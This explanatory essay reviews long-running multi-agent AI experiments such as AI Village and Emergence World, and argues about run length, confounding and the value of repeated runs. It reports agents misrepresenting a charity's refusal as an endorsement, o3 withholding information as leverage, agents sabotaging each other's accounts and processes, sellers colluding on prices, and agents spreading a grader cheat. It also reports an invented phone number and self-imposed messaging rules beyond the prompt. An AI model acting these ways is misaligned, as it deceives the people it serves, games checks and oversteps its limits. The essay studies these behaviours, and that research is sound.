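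Much of the interpretation in *TerraLingua* comes from an "AI Anthropologist", a system of language models that reads the logs without intervening. This has the same weakness as GPT-4o's labelling of roles in Project Sid, because a language model may mistake loosely related actions for a norm or an institution. Claims that one artifact builds on another are easier to check, since anyone can compare the two texts.

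The researchers also found that runs developed differently, and traced the differences to particular inventions and forms of organization. If one invention can redirect a whole society, the laws Claude's agents passed on their first day may have helped keep their town peaceful, along with any influence from the model itself. Researchers could test this by restarting a Claude town without those laws, or by giving a Grok town the same laws at the start. If the Grok town stayed peaceful, that would suggest that early institutions matter a great deal. If its agents still started punching each other within hours, that would strengthen the case that the model explains the difference.

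## Which findings needed a long run?

Emergence World ran for 15 days, but Akkil and colleagues report that each town's overall outcome was "essentially fixed" within the first week. Findings from the other deployments also tended to appear early. Most of the well-known failures began within minutes or hours of running time, and short controlled experiments in 2026 produced similar ones. Long runs were needed mainly to find out whether things such as corrections, partnerships and bad habits lasted.

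### Two reasons why length might matter

Game theory gives one reason to expect more cooperation between agents that will meet again. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward R if both cooperate and a lower payoff P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets the highest payoff, T, and the other gets the lowest, S. In a single game, a player earns a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, a player can discourage defection by cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

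Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Against this strategy, a player that always cooperates can expect R/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A game with that chance of continuing lasts only two rounds on average. Cooperation can unravel even in a game of 1,000 rounds if the players know when it ends. Both players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending therefore matters more than a long run, and a short experiment can have one.

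The formula shows only when cooperation can survive. Two players that always defect are also stable, however likely another round is. Real agents may not think ahead this way. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay its loan even though it had three more months to trade on the same market. Most Village goals also involve no such dilemma. If an agent gains nothing by refusing to help, T equals R, the threshold is zero, and the length of the game shouldn't matter.

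The other reason is that uncorrected errors accumulate. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its actions, independently each time, the chance of n actions without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.67 for 40 actions, about one session in the Village, and it falls below one half at 69 actions. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but at that rate nobody would need to watch for weeks to see a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro has averaged about 176 actions an hour in the Village, so it would have a 17 percent chance of finishing its first hour without one. Adding agents has much the same effect as adding time. If four agents took 40 actions each, the chance that none of them made a mistake would be 20 percent.

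Whether mistakes pile up depends on how many the agents correct. Kozobarich notes that Village agents often catch a mistake within a session. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its actions, a session of 40 actions adds 0.4 mistakes on average. An agent that never corrects any will have about 40 after 100 sessions. An agent that starts each session by fixing half of its existing mistakes will average no more than 0.8, however long it runs.

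When agents rewrite their notes, mistakes become harder to correct, so the number of rewrites may measure a run's length better than hours or days do. An experimenter could make agents rewrite their notes every few minutes and fit a month's worth of rewrites into a day.

Agents can also make more mistakes as their history grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and concludes that failures compound non-linearly with task length. In one 2025 study it cites, web agents succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10 percent when the same task came inside a longer history. They failed mostly by losing track of the objective and getting stuck in loops. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may cope better. The study also shows that researchers can give an agent a long history without waiting for it to build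 one up.

### How long did each finding take?

The table sorts the main findings by how long they took to appear. Active hours are approximate and based on each deployment's schedule at the time.

| Finding | Time to appear | Active hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' scavenger hunt grows out of control | 5 minutes | Less than 0.1 |
| Roles form in Project Sid | Within a 20-minute run | 0.3 |
| Four agents search for a false contact list | 4 days | 8 |
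| A charity's refusal becomes an endorsement used by millions | A week or more | 20 to 25 per week |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes convinced it is trapped | About two weeks | 20 to 30 |
| Emergence World's towns diverge | Within a week | Up to 168, if in continuous real time |

The Village ran for 10 to 25 hours a week in 2025, so most of these findings are closer together in running time than they look. The exception is Emergence World, whose towns may have run around the clock.

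Some findings could also have been made in less time than they took. The contact list spread almost as soon as o3 mentioned it, and the four days were how long the agents went on believing in it. In the charity's case, the agents had to wait for someone to reply to their emails. A researcher could instead send a polite refusal in the first minute and have the agents write dozens of outreach emails the same afternoon. If they exaggerated the reply as before, that would show that most of the week was spent waiting.

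Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline is harder to reproduce in a short test, because it built up over many misclicks. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would develop the same pattern. Researchers could test this by giving some fresh copies Gemini's old notes and others blank ones, then showing them all the same awkward web page. If only the copies with the notes blamed the system, an hour-long test would have captured the effect of two weeks. But the test would still require notes that took a long run to produce.

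Only a long run can show whether a change lasts. In a study that ended in June, the other agents' intervention with Gemini would have looked like a success, but by November Gemini was blaming its tools again. The four-month writing partnership between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 is also evidence of a lasting division of work, which Project Sid's 20-minute roles can't provide.

Akkil and colleagues report a more hopeful example of behaviour that took time to appear. On the twelfth day in their mixed town, the Claude agent Lovely published its statistical article, which analysed 2,110 logged actions and cited four earlier papers from the town. It also registered four predictions, with probabilities, to score later. Akkil and colleagues say short benchmarks can't reveal this kind of behaviour. A researcher could give agents a library of earlier papers in a short test and see whether they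 build on it, but that wouldn't show whether agents would write such papers in the first place.

### What short experiments found in 2026

The most direct evidence about run length comes from a game in which agents had no reason to withhold help from each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) grouped ten agents running the same model and gave each agent two tasks at a time. Each task required four of the 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents, and a public directory listed who had each piece. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and senders kept their own copies. The prompt told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

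A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting, sending and submitting everything as soon as it could. Over five runs per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 161 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 132. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, while the less capable o3-mini completed 103.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the program's score, so it could request information and submit tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15 percent. Language about withholding information or using it as leverage appeared in 39 percent of o3's private reasoning, and one copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task was worth, nearly tripled o3's output. These results suggest that o3 was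 often unwilling to share.

The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software took over its requests, even though the software requested everything o3-mini needed. If o3-mini had simply been unwilling to share, it should have done badly in the original game too. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

Yadav and colleagues also ran the game for 10 and 30 rounds. The table shows the tasks each model completed as a percentage of those the program completed in the same number of rounds.

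| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 41% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 37% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% |

The models' ranking after 10 rounds closely predicts their ranking after 30, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it is a less reliable guide to how well a particular model will do. GPT-5-mini looked as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at first and then fell well behind. o3 seems to have improved with time, though its results at 30 rounds varied a lot between runs. DeepSeek-R1's dip at 20 rounds is probably noise, since its results there varied even more.

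Thirty rounds is still short, and the agents never had to rewrite their notes. We should also be cautious because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best collaborator in this game at every length, became the most troubled agent in the Village. Its score didn't predict this, possibly because the game had no mouse to misclick rather than because the test was short.

In another experiment, the short run may have distorted the result. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), two agents played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma with the same T, R and P as above, choosing a move every second. Each move took effect after a delay, which the researchers varied from 0 to 20 seconds. They ran ten trials per delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4. In the prompt, they told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximize their own reward, but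 didn't suggest exploiting the delay.

In theory, longer delays before retaliation should make cooperation steadily harder. If retaliation takes k rounds to arrive, a defector collects T in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With a five-round delay, δ has to be at least 0.87, which means games must last about eight rounds on average. With a 20-round delay, they must last about 29 rounds on average.

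The agents cooperated less at delays of 5 and 10 seconds. One agent saw that its opponent hadn't retaliated, took this as a sign of patience and defected again. But cooperation partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues explain that slow retaliation leaves less time for one defection to set off another. They support this with a simple simulation that produces the same U-shaped curve.

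In that case, the recovery may result from the 60-second limit. With a 20-second delay, retaliation arrives a third of a game later, so the agents hardly have time to retaliate repeatedly. They also saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so when retaliation arrived, they could no longer see the defection that caused it. A ten-minute game in which agents see more of the history would show whether cooperation still recovers.

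More time doesn't always help. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game where teams of three explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks require agents to act on the same target at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another started. Each of the 13 models tested played with copies of itself. On average, the teams earned about 6 percent of the achievable reward at every difficulty level. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 18.1 percent on the easiest setting and 15.4 percent on the hardest.

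The 6 percent score is better than it sounds, because the maximum covers nine levels that nobody came close to finishing. Three of the researchers, who had the advantage of having designed the game, played the hardest setting and scored 22.1 percent in only 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed. Many of the AI teams survived for a long time without achieving much, so lack of time doesn't seem to have been their main problem.

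ALEM also separates coordination from general ability, which is hard to do in a deployment like the Village. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score on ordinary tasks at every difficulty but earned only 4.2 percent of the coordination reward on the hardest setting. When the researchers stopped agents from sending messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Taking away its notes lowered its coordination score less, to 13.1 percent. Teams that combined different models scored on average 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did when teamed with copies of themselves. Tessera and colleagues tested only six mixed teams, so this last result is early evidence.

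Other short experiments produced serious misconduct within hours. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and without knowing about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution.

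Accounts of the Village's twenty months describe no behavior this aggressive, probably because Village agents have their own computers and rarely have goals that make another agent's success impossible. The aggression depended more on the conflict built into the experiment than on how long it ran.

Self-interested cooperation can appear just as quickly. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight competing sellers a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. This is cooperation in the strict sense because each seller could have gained by undercutting the others, although customers would have paid higher prices.

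Cheating can spread through a large group of agents in less than an hour. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes, one agent found a way to cheat the software that graded the solutions. The trick spread through a shared knowledge library over the next 27 minutes. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure, and others reported the cheating.

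### Do short tests miss what matters?

Akkil and colleagues argue for long runs on the grounds that safety depends on both gradual drift and the influence of other agents. Testing one agent alone does miss problems that arise in groups, but when Anthropic and DeepMind tested groups, the problems appeared within hours. The evidence for testing more agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence for running tests for more days.

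Short tests also let researchers find causes. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour tests per model, a total of 480 hours, which would take the Village about 12 weeks on its current schedule. In that time, the Village would produce a single, unrepeatable sequence of events. With repeated short runs, Anthropic can report how often each model reaches a truce, and Tessera and colleagues can remove the messages and measure what changes.

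Short tests require researchers to know what to look for. Anthropic based its conflicting-goals experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Few people would have thought to test whether an agent turns a polite refusal into an endorsement before the Village's agents did it. Long runs are a good way to discover such failures, even when a short test can reproduce them afterwards.

An hour-long test in Emergence World might have missed the differences between its towns, but a second week added little to the overall findings. Akkil and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to predict a society's fate from its first days. An operator could then step in before any damage became irreversible.

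This pattern was noticed afterwards and has not yet been tested as a prediction. Every agent in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died within the first week, so those two outcomes could hardly have changed later. In Claude's and Gemini's towns, the crime rate barely changed, so the first week was a good guide to the second. But projecting the mixed town's early crime rate forward would have overestimated its later crime.

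"Within the first week" also doesn't specify how early the differences became visible. Researchers could use the published logs to compare the towns after an hour, a day and three days. A short test would have been enough if the towns already looked different after an hour, but differences that took three days to appear would be good evidence for longer tests, though not for 15-day ones.

A real test of early prediction would use new runs. One group of forecasters would see only the first day or two of each run, without knowing which models were in it, and predict how many agents would survive and how much crime would occur. A second group would make the same predictions from only the names of the models. If the second group did as well as the first, an operator would gain more by choosing the right model than by watching the first few days.

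## What do these deployments leave uncontrolled?

A forecasting test like that would need many runs of each set-up, but the Village has run only once. Its operators changed the agents, tools and rules as they went, and sometimes stepped in when a project was failing. Several possible causes often changed at once, which statisticians call confounding, so it is hard to identify what caused an event. A few repeated runs would separate many of these causes, and would cost less than one might expect.

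### One copy of each model

*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that in August 2026 the Village had 27 agents, each running on a different model. With only one agent per model, nobody can tell how much of an agent's behavior comes from its model and how much from its notes, so claims about what a model is like are weaker than they sound.

For example, the team calls DeepSeek-V3.2 the most misaligned model in the Village because it has the highest detected rate of duping other agents. That description may fit this agent but not the model in general, since a second copy with different notes might behave better. DeepSeek also works under unusual conditions. It can't process images, so AI Digest gave it only a command line, and Binksmith writes that it sometimes has to ask other agents to do things on screen. These requests give it more opportunities to mislead them.

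Gemini agents also get extra instructions in their prompt to look up an item's coordinates before clicking on it and never to use two tools in one response, because they kept making these mistakes. A comparison between Gemini and Claude agents is therefore partly a comparison between prompts.

The two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 ran in different scaffolds, so comparing them doesn't show how much one model varies between runs. A better test would start three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with blank notes in the same scaffold. If they differed from each other as much as Gemini differs from Claude, the apparent differences between the models would be weak evidence that the models themselves differ. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defines open-world evaluations as long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers study closely in small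 numbers. It warns that differences between runs of one agent can exceed differences between agents.

### Conditions that changed along the way

AI Digest kept changing the conditions in the Village, so changes in the agents' behaviour over its long span may not be trends. In autumn 2025, the agents became skilled enough to contact people on their own. That winter, AI Digest changed their prompts to stop unsolicited messages. By the following summer, agents running on GPT-5.6 were restricting themselves more than the prompts required. One of them, Luna (not the San Francisco shop manager of the same name), filled its notes with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents.

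This could mean that newer models are more considerate, that an agent's notes gradually make it more cautious, or that the new prompt caused an overreaction. To find out, AI Digest could run fresh GPT-5.6 agents with the old prompt and with the new one.

Accounts differ on when AI Digest closed the chat to viewers, a major change to the deployment. Tekofsky says it closed midway through the merchandise contest and describes July to September 2025 as a period without humans in the chat, but Binksmith says viewers could write there until August. Without a firm date, a comparison of the agents before and after the change could put some weeks in the wrong group.

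AI Digest now publishes a dated changelog with its dataset, covering changes to prompts, tools, memory and the list of agents. A researcher can pick one change and compare how the same agents behaved before and after it. This works only if nothing else important changed at the same time. Anthropic's shop, for instance, got new models, tools and prompts in the same months as the manager.

### How much do staff intervene?

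Sources disagree about how much people are involved in the Village. In a survey of ten open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues list the human role as "Setup-only" in the Village and "Monitoring" in Project Vend. But Binksmith says staff typically send one to four steering messages a week, decide which strangers the agents may contact, and sometimes step in when the agents stray far from their goal. In 2025, staff also repaired Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer, according to AI Village.

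The operators' description is more credible, since they did these things themselves and their messages are visible in the chat. "Setup-only" fits the first months especially poorly, because any viewer could give the agents advice then. The label is surprising because Tekofsky, who works on the Village, is one of the paper's authors. It may refer to how the Village is meant to work, with agents pursuing a goal on their own once they receive it.

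The number of messages also understates their influence, since the single message telling the agents to forget about venues may have saved the park event. The estimate of one to four messages a week may be out of date, because a July 2026 version of AI Village's FAQ gives the new eight-hour day but still describes the interventions in terms of a 20-hour week.

Staff are most likely to step in when something is going wrong, so the Village can't show how its failures would have ended without their help. The search for the nonexistent contact list, for example, might have lasted until the event if a staff member hadn't stepped in.

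Interventions can also hide how little agents help each other. The other agents talked Gemini out of its belief in a hostile adversary only after a staff member made helping Gemini everyone's goal. This is good evidence that they could help, but not that they would have helped without being asked.

### The removal of o3

AI Digest removed OpenAI's o3 from the Village after the model had, according to Tekofsky, repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months. Removing it was reasonable for the project, but makes the Village's improvement harder to interpret.

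A Village that works better after o3's departure may have better models, or it may only have lost its most disruptive member. Suppose four agents each finish 80 percent of their tasks and a fifth finishes none, so the group averages 64 percent. Removing the fifth agent raises the average to 80 percent, although no agent has improved. The effect of removing o3 could be larger, because o3 also distracted the other agents.

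Because of o3's removal, we also can't tell from the Village whether a group can learn to cope with an unreliable member. The agents might have learned to check o3's claims or to ignore them. AI Digest could still test this, because retired agents can return with their memory intact. It could run two copies of the Village for a week, with o3 in only one, and see whether the newer agents still follow o3's lead.

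Other agents have left for different reasons. AI Digest retired xAI's Grok 4 because it couldn't work out how to use the Village's tools, and some agents leave when their developer shuts the model down. The remaining agents therefore suit this scaffold, and Grok 4's absence isn't evidence of how well or badly it cooperates. By June 2026, AI Digest hadn't needed to retire a disruptive agent for many months, so removals should distort comparisons within 2026 much less.

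### Viewers and suspected tests

In the Village's first months, viewers took part. AI Digest records that in June 2025 a viewer called UnusualSquirrel gave the agents "7D OS", a framework for organizing their work under seven headings, including Spirit and Void. If agents had adopted such a scheme, someone who saw only their documents might have thought the agents had invented it.

Closing the chat stopped this kind of advice, but Tekofsky notes that viewers often still served as the agents' audience and customers. We therefore can't tell from the Village's sales and subscriber counts how well agents would do with people who had never heard of them. A conference venue in Berkeley, California, that is popular with AI safety researchers turned down the agents' request to host the 2025 event, partly because holding it there would have felt less genuine than using a mainstream venue.

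By late 2025, the agents increasingly suspected that someone was testing them, which may also have changed their behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this suspicion matters much less for tests of ability than for tests of how an agent chooses to behave. An agent that publishes a working website has shown that it can, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But when the Claude agents refused to use a chess program in the tournament, they may have done so out of honesty or because they expected someone to check.

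An agent that suspects its surroundings are a simulation could also behave worse, because it may see less harm in sending a charity's staff an invented success story. So it isn't safe to assume that agents in the real world would behave worse than Village agents do.

Telling agents about a test doesn't remove the problem. Kapoor and colleagues told an agent that they were evaluating it and would count any avoidable requests for help. When Apple asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking. The researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this.

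### Which episodes reach the public?

Most people know the Village through stories that its operators or fans chose to tell. Binksmith says AI Digest can report only a fraction of what happens, and that its staff miss much of the rest. The strangest events probably make the best stories, so published accounts can't show how common a behaviour is.

The dataset contains about 123,000 chat messages, enough to find an example of almost anything. If agents did something odd in only one message out of 10,000, there would still be about 12 examples, more than enough for an article.

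*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* goes through more than a dozen features of the OpenAI incident, from leaders emerging to agents leaving each other notes, and finds something similar in the Village for most of them. The team argues that people could have predicted many of these features from the Village. This argument is weaker because the team picked observations to fit the incident after the fact, which it acknowledges, though it also reports some differences. The team could make a stronger case by publishing predictions about the next incident beforehand, including behaviours it expects not to see.

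Selection also affects the reports on the other deployments. Anthropic and Andon Labs wrote the main accounts of their shop, and Akkil and colleagues chose which run of each town to report. Kapoor and colleagues find that accounts of open-world evaluations often come only from the people who ran them.

Tekofsky defends the Village as providing existence proofs, not controlled measurements, and says that another run might turn out completely differently. This is a good defence of some claims. A single park event is enough to show that agents can help bring 23 people together. But an account of the event has to include the human help, because it shows only what the agents and those people could do together.

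The defence doesn't cover comparisons. Tekofsky's review also says that Claude agents led on nearly every goal, that OpenAI agents tend to disregard goals, and that late-2025 agents substantially outperformed earlier ones. These claims may well be right, but one example of each can't establish what usually happens.

### How many runs would be enough?

A few repeats can be surprisingly informative when the difference between two designs is large. Suppose a researcher runs one design three times and every run collapses, then runs another design three times and every run survives. If the design made no difference, the three collapses would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. The number of ways to choose three runs out of six is

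6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

With three runs of each design, there are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six. Only one of these puts all the collapses in the first design, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 20. With four runs of each design, there are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight, and the probability falls to 1 in 70.

These probabilities are one-sided, which is appropriate if the researcher predicted which design would collapse. Without that prediction, the opposite result would have been just as striking, so the probabilities double to 1 in 10 and 1 in 35. Exceptions also matter a great deal in samples this small. If one of the four runs of the second design had collapsed too, the one-sided probability would rise from 1 in 70 to 1 in 14.

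The sample size here is the number of runs, not the number of agents. Ten agents that die in the same town are not ten independent results, because they share a history and affect each other's chances of survival. Akkil and colleagues don't say exactly how many times they repeated each town. If they ran the Claude and Grok towns at least three times each, they have much stronger evidence that the model matters than the single published run of each provides.

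Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the Village costs about $50,000 a year. Binksmith's June 2026 figure for computing and infrastructure is about $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. The lower estimate may describe the smaller Village of 2025. The table shows the cost of repeating two designs, using Kapoor and colleagues' estimate for year-long runs and Binksmith's for week-long runs.

| Runs of each design | Probability of a perfect split by chance | Total cost, year-long runs | Total cost, week-long runs |
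|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $100,000 | $4,600 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | $200,000 | $9,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 | $300,000 | $13,800 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 | $400,000 | $18,500 |

Repeating whole years is expensive. The last row would cost $960,000 at Binksmith's rate. But a Village goal usually lasted a week in early 2026, and many of the best-known failures took a week or less. AI Digest could have tested one such finding with four runs of each design for under $20,000. The same test would cost more now that the Village has more agents and longer days, and staff time would be extra.

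The runs would also have to be independent, which is difficult on the open internet. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the information available to agents grows over time. The 2026 fundraisers got their wrong figure for the earlier campaign from a page that another agent had left, and agents in a repeated run could likewise find work from the previous run. Doing the runs at the same time would reduce this problem, but the fundraisers would then compete for the same donors.

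Repeating a deployment only reduces the influence of chance. If a prompt suggests crime to the agents, eight runs with that prompt measure its effect more precisely but don't show what the agents would do under a different prompt.

### What should operators record?

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for running and reporting open-world evaluations. Researchers should:

- state which ability they are measuring and what a success would show;
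- allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do so;
- analyse the agents' logs and publish them;
- monitor agents as they work, for example with a second agent that flags problems;
- rehearse the set-up before the real run;
- report the cost alongside the results.

Their own experiment shows how useful a record of interventions can be. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times. Four of those times were because of Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a software crash, and only one was because the agent failed, having lost track of its login details. The total alone would have made the agent look much less capable. The logs also revealed the invented phone number, which no one could have learned about from the app's approval alone.

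The Village does well at publishing logs but is less clear about what it measures. The goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" has no agreed measure of success, so AI Digest has to decide afterwards what to count. Staff messages are in the chat, but a running list of staff messages, approvals and repairs, with the reason for each, would make it much easier to separate the agents' work from the staff's.

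The paper's six recommendations don't include repeated runs, though it suggests reporting success rates over many attempts where feasible. It also accepts that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models. Leaving repetition optional is reasonable for early warning of what agents can do, but it isn't enough to explain why groups of agents succeed or fail.

### Are these projects mainly publicity?

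In 2025, one supporter gave the Village $100,000 and argued that the AI safety community should spend about $4 million a year on it. Critics replied that AI already gets plenty of attention and that companies put on their own impressive demonstrations. They said that if the real benefit is to build public support for slowing AI down, donors should fund campaigns for that directly. Others worried that developers would use such projects to find and fix their agents' weaknesses, which would speed up AI progress.

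The supporter expected to learn about as much from the Village as from METR, an organization that tests the abilities of advanced models, and thought that better public understanding outweighed the added hype. A donor who had given $25,000 made a more scientific case on Manifund, a funding site, arguing that watching different models work on the same goal in the same environment gives insight into their personalities. The donor acknowledged that extracting these insights in a useful form is challenging.

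The critics are right that an entertaining story isn't good evidence about causes, and that an operator who wants an audience has a reason to favour entertaining failures. But the Village is more than publicity, because researchers can now test for behaviour seen there, such as agents presenting a charity's refusal as an endorsement.

The $4 million is harder to justify. The supporter wanted to run dozens of agents around the clock, but a bigger Village would still be a single run. By the paper's estimate, the same money would pay for 80 year-long runs of a small Village. A tenth of it would cover the table's four runs of each of two designs.

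### Improvements already under way

The released logs are the best remedy for selective publication because they let outsiders count how often something happened instead of relying on chosen examples. They also include about 165,000 memory entries, so a researcher can trace when an agent recorded a false belief in its notes and whether it ever recorded a correction.

AI Digest reviews each request for access. It has not released the Village's code or the exact prompts behind each response, though it may share the prompts with vetted researchers. Outsiders can check many claims about what the agents did, but they can't rerun the Village. AI Digest also warns that agents misreport events and advises researchers to check the screenshots.

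Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, say that exploring transcripts can't establish rigorous evidence without systematic statistical analysis. In their example, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many of the agents' refusals because the agents phrased them differently. A search for lies in the Village would have the same problem, so researchers would need to check a sample by hand, including messages that the search hadn't flagged.

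AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* also lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the Village's data and writing up the findings. The grants reduce the operators' control over which episodes become known, though the operators still choose who gets the money. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who have no affiliation with the project, had already shown that outsiders can find important patterns by watching it.

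More analysis of the same history cannot make up for having only one copy of each model, but new experiments could. According to MATS's *AI Village*, researchers in this AI safety mentoring programme can run their own version of the Village on its computing budget if their project is approved. One suggested project compares teams of different models with teams of copies. Running several copies of each model would show how much copies of the same model vary, provided that each kind of team gets several runs.

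AI Digest now also runs a side Village of 11 agents that is open to people. If it gave some of these agents the same models, notes and goals as agents in the closed Village, the comparison would show what viewers contribute. At present, the two Villages may differ in too many other ways to isolate the viewers' contribution.

Parallel worlds like Emergence World's control for changing conditions, because every town has the same rules and resources and runs for the same period. Live news and weather still make it hard to trace an event to a single cause, but Akkil and colleagues can switch them off. They have released logs only for the representative run of each town, so the logs don't yet show how much the runs varied.

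Single-agent baselines show whether the group adds anything to what one agent can do alone. They also remove the interference that Tekofsky lists among the Village's limitations, where a weaker agent derails a stronger one. AI Digest has already run a few of these baselines and repeated the gaming contest without a shared chat. It could make both far more useful by publishing the goals, the number of runs and the scores. Akkil and colleagues could do the same for their unreported runs, and neither team would need to run any more agents.
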